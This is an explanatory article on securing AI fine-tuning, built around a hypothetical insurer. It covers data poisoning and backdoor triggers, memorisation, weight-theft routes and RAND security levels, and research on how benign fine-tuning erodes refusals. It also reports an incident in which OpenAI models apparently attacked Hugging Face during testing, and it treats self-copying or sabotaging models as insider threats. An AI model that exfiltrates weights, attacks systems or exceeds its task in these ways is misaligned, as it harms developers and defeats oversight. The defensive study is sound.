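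Hashes show that an approved file has changed, while lineage tracking records the data's history, including which system exported a conversation, which script cleaned it, who edited it and which version went into training. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a compromised Python package could alter training data unnoticed, and a lineage record would help developers find the unexplained change. The coalition also wants developers to protect the record of how much data they draw from each source, since changing those proportions can bias a model even when the examples stay the same. Neither hashes nor lineage tracking can detect data that was false from the beginning, but if the insurer later finds a bad conversation, it can use the lineage record to trace everything else that came from the same employee or import.

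Filtering removes data that breaks a rule or looks unusual. A filter can reject conversations in the wrong format, repeated text, known malicious links and answers that contradict company policy. It could also have rejected most of Claude's successful data, because fiction and role-play do not belong in a set of claims conversations. Filters miss subliminal traits and carefully written poison. Clarke and colleagues propose, but have not tested, removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, because a model could learn to use them as triggers.

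Human reviewers may notice things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a promise that no real claims handler would make, but how much they find depends on how much they read. If 50 of the insurer's 20,000 conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise the poisoned conversation. With random samples, reviewers also spend most of their time on ordinary conversations, so the insurer should have them read extra conversations from new sources and from any employee whose conversations look unlike the rest.

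The agencies suggest training several models on different datasets or subsets and investigating any that behave differently from the others. This can expose differences that nobody would see by reading the data. If the insurer splits the conversations at random into four groups, each group gets about 12 of the 50 poisoned ones. That may be too few to create a backdoor, so all four models could look normal while the full model does not. Grouping by source keeps the poison together, but a group that is mostly poison may also look harmless, as in the German experiment. A better comparison is between a model trained on all the data and a set of models that each leave out a different source. That takes more training runs, and a difference will show up only if the test questions include the trigger.

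A related method combines the predictions of models trained on different datasets for the same task. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), this can keep a subliminal trait out of the combined answers if only a minority of the datasets carry it, although individual models can still learn the trait.

The last defence is to keep everything needed to retrain: earlier versions of the dataset, the cleaning scripts, the training settings and a verified copy of the base model. The insurer can then discard the adapter, drop the suspect source and train again. A single pass through the data takes roughly 2.4 hours on one chip, so retraining may take less time than proving exactly which conversations caused the problem. It works only if somebody notices the problem and can identify a version from before it began. Old versions also contain customers' personal details, so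 the insurer must set a lawful retention period and protect them as carefully as the current data.

### When a model repeats private records

A model can memorise parts of its training data. Given the start of a real complaint, the insurer's assistant might complete it with the customer's name and diagnosis. Attackers may extract text, check whether a record was in the training set, or infer general facts about the data, according to NCSC New Zealand and its partners. These attacks happen when the model is in use, but the best time to prevent them is before training.

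Deduplication removes repeated records, which a model is more likely to memorise. Support systems often create such repeats by copying the same complaint into several tickets. Exact copies are easy to find with hashes, but finding near-copies requires comparing their wording. Deduplication does not help with a sensitive record that appears only once. Each extra training pass repeats every record, so the insurer should use no more passes than it needs.

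Redaction deletes private details or replaces them with invented ones. Software finds policy numbers and email addresses fairly easily because they follow a pattern, but names, nicknames and medical histories are harder to find. If the conversations contained 100,000 such details and the software caught 99%, 1,000 would remain. A description such as "the only dentist in the village" can also identify somebody without using a name. The agencies point out that redaction does not prevent extraction attacks, but it reduces the harm when one succeeds.

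The agencies also suggest generating synthetic data from the real records when the content is sensitive, but they advise developers to prefer real data because generated data can introduce bias. A model that writes synthetic conversations could also pass on hidden traits to the model trained on them. It could copy a real customer's details as well, so synthetic conversations need redaction checks too.

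Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what the finished model can reveal about any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. For any set S of possible trained models, a differentially private training method satisfies:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

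ε (epsilon) limits the possible loss of privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. δ should be far below 1 divided by the number of records, which for the insurer is 1/20,000. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's record was in the training set, then, ignoring δ, studying the model can raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1, but to 99.97% when ε is 8. A supplier that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has therefore promised very little.

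The usual method of training with differential privacy limits how far any single example can move the weights, then adds random noise to each update. Both steps reduce accuracy. The limit weakens what the model learns from unusual examples, such as questions about rare policies, and the noise makes what it learns from the rest less precise. A lower ε requires more noise, which reduces accuracy most on small datasets because there are fewer examples to average it out. The insurer should train one adapter with differential privacy and one without, and compare them on the same policy questions. If accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, the private version would miss the insurer's 90% standard, and the insurer would have to collect more data, accept a higher ε or rely on redaction.

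The differential privacy guarantee normally covers one record at a time. If a customer has ten conversations in the set, an ε of 1 becomes 10 for that customer, so the insurer should treat all of a customer's conversations as one record. For the same reason, differential privacy offers little protection against poisoning. With 50 poisoned records and an ε of 1, the factor e^ε grows to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

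The insurer can also test for memorisation directly. Before training, it adds a few invented records with random policy numbers, and after training it prompts the assistant with the start of each record. If the assistant completes a policy number, it has memorised that record and has probably memorised some real ones. If it does not, the risk is lower, but an attacker with more time or a better prompt might still extract real records.

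## Who and what should have access to the training systems and the weights?

Only the people and programs that need a model's weights for their work should have access to them, and most of those should be able to use the weights but not copy them. How much further an organisation should go depends on who is likely to attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the most capable states. Press reports in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The insurer needs roughly SL2, plus some of the SL3 measures against insiders. Limiting how fast data can leave a system helps protect very large models but hardly protects an adapter, because the file is so small.

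### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, reviewed past attacks and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They fall into these groups:

- Ordinary hacking (15 ways): attackers exploit software that nobody has updated, steal passwords, break the access controls, or find a forgotten copy with weaker protection.
- Physical access (7): these range from planting a small device to an armed break-in. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.
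- People (5): an attacker bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets an accomplice hired.
- Weaknesses specific to AI (5): one is distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the answers of the old one.
- Suppliers (3): the attacker goes through a company whose equipment, code or services the developer uses.
- Eavesdropping and isolated networks (3): attackers tap a cable, measure the signals that a machine gives off, or smuggle software into a network with no outside connection.

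Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, though mostly to steal things other than model weights. A defence against one group of methods does little against the rest, so a bribed engineer could still steal the weights from a company with excellent passwords.

RAND also defined five classes of attacker and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, which are mainly state operations. An organisation that does not expect states to attack it can therefore leave out some of the most expensive defences.

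Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Minimum access, a second login factor, regular updates, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a separate system, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
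| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by two people, staff screening, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, restrictions on hardware suppliers, eight independent layers |

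A layer is independent if it should hold even after all the others fail. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most to an ordinary company, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how many attacks each one stops. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents the lists as benchmarks for security teams rather than as a compliance standard.

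The framework also covers only theft, and it excludes models whose weights are already public. Its levels therefore apply to the insurer's adapter and any merged model. The public base model instead needs protection against alteration, which the hash checks provide.

### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach with the technology of the time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for reaching it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers, and they want those developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The expected attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

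The design has three main boundaries, one inside another:

1. The building: secure areas have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and double-door entrances that admit only authorised people. Two authorised people must be present at all times.
2. The network: it has no connection to the internet. It may link several sites, but the traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.
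3. The weight enclave: this part of the network holds the weights and the few systems that need them directly, such as those for training and running the model. It runs only tested and signed code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

Researchers may write and run code freely only outside the enclave, in confined environments elsewhere on the network that have no direct access to the weights. This arrangement is intended mainly for a laboratory whose models do much of its AI research, because such a laboratory could gain a great deal from a model that it never offers to the public.

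Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a control overlay on NIST's catalogue, but it contains only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. They leave some questions open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody has a reliable way to detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. Each enclave must also stay in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives, which could make training one model across several sites impractical.

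The team is now building prototype SL5 data centres with AI developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (2026) included talks on the SL5 overlay and on a separate RAND standard for SL3. The same month, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) reviewed threats and gaps in protection at AI data centres. These projects may eventually replace RAND's benchmarks with requirements that an auditor can check.

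### What level have the leading developers reached?

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

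According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of software flaws outside the scope of the company's current safeguards. It also said that no leading developer could protect against them. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so a company that cannot promise to stop the more sophisticated insiders probably falls a little short of it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also describes current best practice at leading developers as below SL5.

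The companies have published some of their measures. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the only programs that staff computers may run, and early limits on the data leaving systems that hold weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2025, calls for layered defences, managed access and outside audits for its more capable models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from the same year, refers to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for more dangerous capabilities.

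These documents show what the companies intend, but outsiders can rarely check how well they carry it out. That gives customers of a fine-tuning service one more reason to insist on audit rights.

### Separate identities for people, pipelines and agents

An access system can't set different permissions for people and programs that share a login. If the engineer, the training script and an AI coding agent all use the engineer's password, each can do everything the engineer can, and the log will show only one name. The insurer has already divided its project into five automated jobs with separate credentials. Its staff and any agents need their own identities too.

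Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the training script. The agent needs to read and edit the code and run it on invented conversations, but it does not need the real conversations, the adapter or the password for the live system. If the agent has its own identity, it can have only the permissions it needs for an hour, and they expire when the task ends. If a malicious instruction in a software library then misleads the agent, the damage is limited to the code, and another person can review the changes before they go into use.

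An incident in July 2026 shows why agents need such limits. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out during internal testing. Developers therefore cannot assume that an agent will stay within its task just because it is being tested. The agent's environment should have no credentials for other systems and no open route to the internet. The agent should also be unable to change the settings or reference answers that determine its score.

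Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a form of insider threat. Many defences against spies also work against such a model, because both need credentials, a way to run code and a way to get data out. Their draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at misaligned models.

RAND suggests limiting how many people have access at SL3. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. The experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, and others called a cut that large unnecessary or unworkable. The insurer can allow far fewer than 20 people to make copies, since perhaps two engineers and a deputy ever need to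 move the adapter.

Permissions should also end when people no longer need them. An engineer who moves to another team often keeps old access because nobody remembers to remove it. For SL3, RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access, so people have to renew their permissions regularly.

### Approval by two people

If a sensitive action requires two people's approval, one dishonest employee or one stolen password is not enough to carry it out. In the simplest version, one person requests the action and the system waits until another approves it. The insurer could require this for exporting an adapter, copying the raw conversations and putting a new adapter into the live assistant.

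A rule requiring two approvals fails if somebody can bypass it. RAND warns about "force" options that skip the review, and about people who open the files directly instead of using the approved tool. Changes to the workflow also need two approvals, because an administrator who can change it alone can remove the second approval.

Cryptography can enforce the rule more strongly by splitting an encryption key between two people. Suppose the key K is a string of bits. The system generates a random string A of the same length and combines the two:

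B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the key K is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is K ⊕ A, or 1101. One person holds A and another holds B. Together they can recover K by computing A ⊕ B, which is 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. Neither person can learn anything about the key from one part alone, because every possible K is equally consistent with it. Real keys are much longer, usually 256 bits.

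The two parts of the key should be combined only inside protected hardware. If they are combined on an ordinary laptop, its owner can keep the whole key and use it again without the other person.

Two-person approval can fail if the two people collude or the second approves everything without looking. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. If an attacker takes over two employees' computers and uses them to propose and approve a change, colleagues then have at least a day to notice it. Approval by automated agents can also fail, because the same malicious instruction may compromise both the agent that requests an action and the one that approves it. At least one of the approvals should therefore come from a person.

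### Using weights without being able to copy them

Most people who work with a model want its answers or a better version of it, and do not need the file itself. RAND describes three ways to let authorised staff work with weights at SL3 while making copying difficult:

- Restricted functions: staff can send text and receive the model's answers, or run a training step through functions that the security team has reviewed.
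- Free code with limited output: staff can run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the results leave through a narrow channel, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour.
- An isolated room: staff can do anything with the weights on computers with no outside connections, but no electronic devices may enter or leave.

The first option depends on careful review, because a harmless-looking function can expose the whole model. If a function returns any single weight on request, a short script can use it to retrieve all 70 billion. Many common tools for debugging and studying a model's internals give full access to the weights, so researchers who adopt these restrictions lose some of their usual tools.

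The insurer can apply the first option with little effort. Its training job writes the adapter directly to the registry, the live assistant loads it from there, and staff test it by sending the assistant questions. No engineer ever has the adapter on a laptop. The training job runs in a separate cloud account and cannot open internet connections. If it needs a new software library, someone downloads and checks the library elsewhere first.

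A separate environment also protects the training run from the rest of the company. Without one, an attacker who gets into an ordinary office computer might find a shared folder of conversations or a saved password for the training server.

### Encryption in use and hardware attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to do arithmetic. An administrator of the machine might then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by running the model in a protected part of the hardware that even the administrator's software cannot read.

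The owner of the weights still needs to know that a distant machine really has this protection and is running the right program. Remote attestation provides that evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a new system uses it, in roughly these steps:

1. The owner sends the weights in encrypted form and leaves the key with a separate service, the key broker.
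2. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge that works only once, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. The hardware measures the running program, much as a hash identifies a file, and signs the measurement together with the challenge and a temporary key.
4. The broker checks the signature, its certificates and whether anyone has revoked them, and compares the measurement with the conditions that the owner approved.
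5. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Attestation shows which program is running, but an approved program can still have a flaw. RAND therefore recommends that the program output only the model's responses, never the weights or their key. It also recommends that the key be created and kept inside the protected hardware, and that this hardware resist physical attacks. In 2024, the versions for AI chips did not resist such attacks.

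Confidential computing still has some of these gaps. Thiergart and colleagues found that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected environment in the server's main processor, and that vendors exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Current chips also cannot prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. These limits matter most to a laboratory that expects spies inside its data centre. Confidential computing already helps a company that mainly worries about a curious administrator at its cloud provider.

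Pogorelec describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026 as a developer preview. It is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on their own machines. A contract can forbid copying, but builders normally have no technical way to enforce it once a customer has the weights. The manifest lets builders set the conditions for decrypting the weights and withdraw access later.

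The public evidence for the standard is thin so far. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration runs in one ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but a builder would still have to test the machine that will hold the weights.

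Even with more testing, the broker could not tell an attacker's signature from a real one if the attacker had physically extracted the signing key from a chip. Withdrawing access stops the broker from releasing the key that decrypts the weights again, but it cannot recall weights that somebody has already copied. The standard could suit the insurer if it wanted to run its adapter on another company's machines, but on the insurer's own servers it would add complexity for little benefit.

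### Logs that an intruder cannot rewrite

A log should record which identity accessed which file, when, from where and how much it read. At SL2, RAND recommends storing these records in a system that accepts new entries but prevents edits to old ones, because intruders often try to delete their traces. At SL4, hardware enforces this by sending the records over a one-way link to a separate network, so an attacker who controls the main system can add false entries but cannot reach earlier ones.

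A log helps only if somebody acts on it. The testing job reads the insurer's adapter after training and the live assistant reads it at startup, so unusual access is easy to spot. An alert should go out if any other identity opens the file, or if the assistant reads it when nobody has restarted the service. This probably takes a day to set up, and it would catch a thief that a general alarm for large downloads would miss.

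Large laboratories have a harder time monitoring their systems and responding to suspicious activity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that the methods used to monitor ordinary company networks may not be feasible at the data speeds of AI systems. Shutting down a training cluster also wastes expensive computing time, which may make staff slower to respond.

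Some defenders add a honeypot, such as a fake weights file that no employee has a reason to open, so that any access triggers an alarm. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective. Staff also need an easy way to report concerns, because colleagues can notice things that software does not. According to a US defence department report that RAND cites, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest.

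### How far can limits on outgoing data protect a model?

A large model is hard to steal partly because it is large. If hardware limits how fast data can leave a system, a thief needs a long time to copy the weights even after defeating every other defence. The time is the size of the file divided by the permitted speed:

t = S / R

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying it takes 20 million seconds, or about 231 days, which gives the defenders months to notice. An adapter of 200 megabytes takes 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. The table compares this speed with the much stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND gives as an example for SL3:

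| File | Size | At 100 kilobytes a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 231 days | 571 years |
| The same model at 4 bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 58 days | 143 years |
| The insurer's merged model | 140 gigabytes | 16 days | 40 years |
| The insurer's adapter | 550 megabytes | 92 minutes | 57 days |
| A smaller adapter | 200 megabytes | 33 minutes | 21 days |

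The second row matters because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Models often work well at four bits per weight, and part of a model may be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a thief needs to steal at most a tenth of the model's full size. For the trillion-parameter model, that would cut the time from 231 days to 23.

At SL4, RAND suggests that all connections combined should release no more than about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would be more than 30 times too high. The limit also has to apply to all users combined. Under another RAND suggestion, for SL3, 50 researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte of results a month. Together they could remove 500 gigabytes in ten months, enough for a complete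 copy of the model at four bits per weight.

Some experts found the approach as a whole extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive. How well it works depends largely on how much data has to leave anyway. An internal research model can send out short summaries of its results, but a popular public chatbot must send out text for millions of users.

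Limiting outgoing data is not a practical way to protect an adapter, because the file is too small. To make a 200-megabyte file take 231 days to copy out, the insurer would have to limit all outgoing data to 10 bytes a second, or about ten letters. The assistant could not answer even one customer at a reasonable speed. Thiergart and colleagues say that the model must be much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they call for other controls where it is not.

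Merging the adapter into the base model does not solve the problem either, even though the merged file is 140 gigabytes. The base model is public, so a thief who can run code on the server can subtract it from the merged model and compress the difference to roughly the size of the original adapter before sending it out.

The insurer should therefore protect its adapter like a password file. It can encrypt the adapter with a key that only the testing and live systems may use, and require two approvals for any export. It should also restrict where data can go, not just how much. If the live assistant can send text only to the customer chat service, a thief cannot upload the adapter directly to an outside server. A determined attacker could still hide pieces of it in ordinary answers, but that is slower and requires control of the assistant's software.

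### Ideas are harder to contain than files

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to techniques and know-how, such as a more efficient training method. They consulted 20 experts and found 44 ways to obtain such ideas. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, so a stolen idea can save a rival a lot of time and money. It can also improve every later model the rival trains.

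An output limit cannot protect an idea that fits into one conversation. Ideas also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. They define five levels that match those for weights. A company has to protect the underlying model at a suitable level first. The two lowest levels are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. The two highest could restrict researchers' travel and communication, and might need government help.

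Compartmentalisation slows research, because people often solve problems by talking to colleagues in other teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas a company should keep secret. Most companies that fine-tune models have few such ideas to protect. The insurer uses published methods, and its training settings would help a competitor much less than its customer conversations would.

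### Which measures does the insurer need?

The insurer is a likely target for criminals and dishonest employees, but a foreign state has little reason to spend a fortune on an assistant that explains flood cover. A leading laboratory has to consider such an attack. The same control can therefore take very different forms:

| Control | The insurer | A leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | One for every person, job and agent, with hardware login keys for staff | The same, with repeated screening and strict limits on numbers |
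| Two approvals | For exports and new live versions | For every sensitive action on the weights and the code that protects them |
| Training environment | A separate cloud account with no open route to the internet | Physically separate systems, and eventually a fully isolated network |
| Encryption in use | Worth considering on rented machines | Necessary from SL4 |
| Logs | Protected records and alerts for unusual access | The same, with one-way hardware links and a specialised team |
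| Outgoing data | A short list of permitted destinations, with alerts on volume | A hard limit in the hardware |
| Building | An ordinary secure data centre | Guards, device bans and, at SL5, shielded rooms |

RAND generally advises organisations to implement one level properly before spending heavily on the next. The insurer should start with all of SL2, because a second approval would be of little use if the server were unpatched. It can then add the inexpensive SL3 measures, namely two-person approval, expiring permissions and interfaces that keep the adapter off laptops.

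It does not need to reach SL3 in full. That level calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. A large insurer may employ that many for other reasons, but hiring them to protect one adapter would be hard to justify.

The strictest access rules should apply to the raw conversations, because the insurer can train a new adapter in a few hours but cannot make customers' medical details private again after a leak. Only the data preparation job and a few named people should be able to read the conversations, and copying them should require two approvals.

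## Why does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety behaviour, even with harmless data?

Fine-tuning often makes a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Researchers first measured this in 2023 and have since found it in newer models with up to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. There are several competing explanations. Training on varied instructions usually weakens safety behaviour more than training on a single task, and full fine-tuning weakens it more than training an adapter. About 100 unusual examples picked from a harmless dataset can weaken it more than the whole dataset. Training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can also change behaviour far outside that subject.

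### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each run made one pass through the data. The team then sent every model 330 requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5:

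| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures vary because each dataset had its own system prompt. Safety fell most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Weaker safety on fraud is a problem for an insurer, whose assistant might become more willing to help a customer invent a claim.

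The team suggested that fine-tuning might make the model forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless.

### Results on newer models

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. They trained each version on 1,600 examples from one of five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions, while GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) each focus on a single task.

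In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. For seven of the models, the team trained 21 adapters on each dataset. Alpaca caused a rise of that size in all 21, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The two task datasets had little effect on this share, except in OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. Llama 3.1 8B began to write a plan for robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on the same amount of GSM8K.

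The insurer's conversations probably resemble the riskier group, because customers ask all sorts of questions and staff nearly always try to help.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only 100 Alpaca examples, and its share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they first gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, the share before fine-tuning fell to 0%, but the same 100 examples still raised it to 59.6%.

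Their settings were harsh, and the first of these models also fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, so an ordinary quality check might have caught it. But with an adapter trained on 5,000 examples, the MMLU score fell only to 65.3%, while unsafe answers reached 44.8%. An insurer that tested only knowledge and accuracy could easily approve such a model.

The problem also affects models that process sound, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026).

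### Safety training that mainly shapes the first words

One explanation is that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the version without safety training to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. In the equivalent version of Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

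To see where safety training had changed the model, the team compared the two versions at each token of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to w as the next token, q(w) is the probability from the untrained version, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero where the two versions agree. If the only possible openings were "I" and "Sure", and the safety-trained version gave "I" 95% and "Sure" 5% while the untrained version gave "I" 20% and "Sure" 80%, D would be about 1.34. In the real models, D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first words of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued with harmful content more than half the time.

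If refusals depend on so few words, a small change to the opening could remove them. Training on thousands of helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely, which could cause that change. But the team's direct evidence comes from harmful data. When they fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

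Safety training can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text throughout the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training. This made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening words of the answer, but it doesn't show whether their safety behaviour would survive further fine-tuning.

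### Recognising harm without refusing it

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models forget what is harmful. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests using the internal numbers of each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They took readings at two points: the last token of the request, and the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. They measured separation as:

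d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the two groups. "Retention" is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before it, and a value of 1 means the probe works as well as before.

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in the versions with weaker refusals and 0.87 in the others. Versions that answered harmful requests more often had lost more separation at this second point.

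This is good evidence against simple forgetting, at least for these models. It does not establish that the change before the answer causes the weaker refusals, because a probe shows what information is present, not how the model uses it. The probes also worked less well on requests from other sources, where versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer.

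Guo and colleagues describe the fault as broken routing: the model still represents harm internally, but its last layers no longer turn that into a refusal. They measured the balance between refusing and complying as:

m = highest score for a refusal word − highest score for a compliance word

These are the scores the model uses to choose the first word of its answer, so it leans towards refusing when m is positive. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost difference in m. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state almost directly determines the next word.

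The ease of restoring safety behaviour is more convincing evidence. After a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, training it on 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Ten examples could hardly have taught it from scratch what is harmful. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry", without any training, cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

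Guo and colleagues also measured "sharpness", which is how strongly a tiny change to the weights can affect an answer:

A = largest eigenvalue of (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

For each of N test requests, g is the gradient, a list of how the probability of the correct answer (on a log scale) responds to a small change in each weight. The largest eigenvalue gives the average squared response in the most sensitive direction. After the 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science questions. This could explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals more than knowledge.

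### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose that the danger lies in harmless requests that the model would have refused. Training it to answer those requests may teach it to refuse less in general. They tested this by inserting alarming keywords into ordinary instructions and keeping the original harmless answers:

| Keywords added | Training requests refused beforehand | Harmful requests answered afterwards |
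|---|---|---|
| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |

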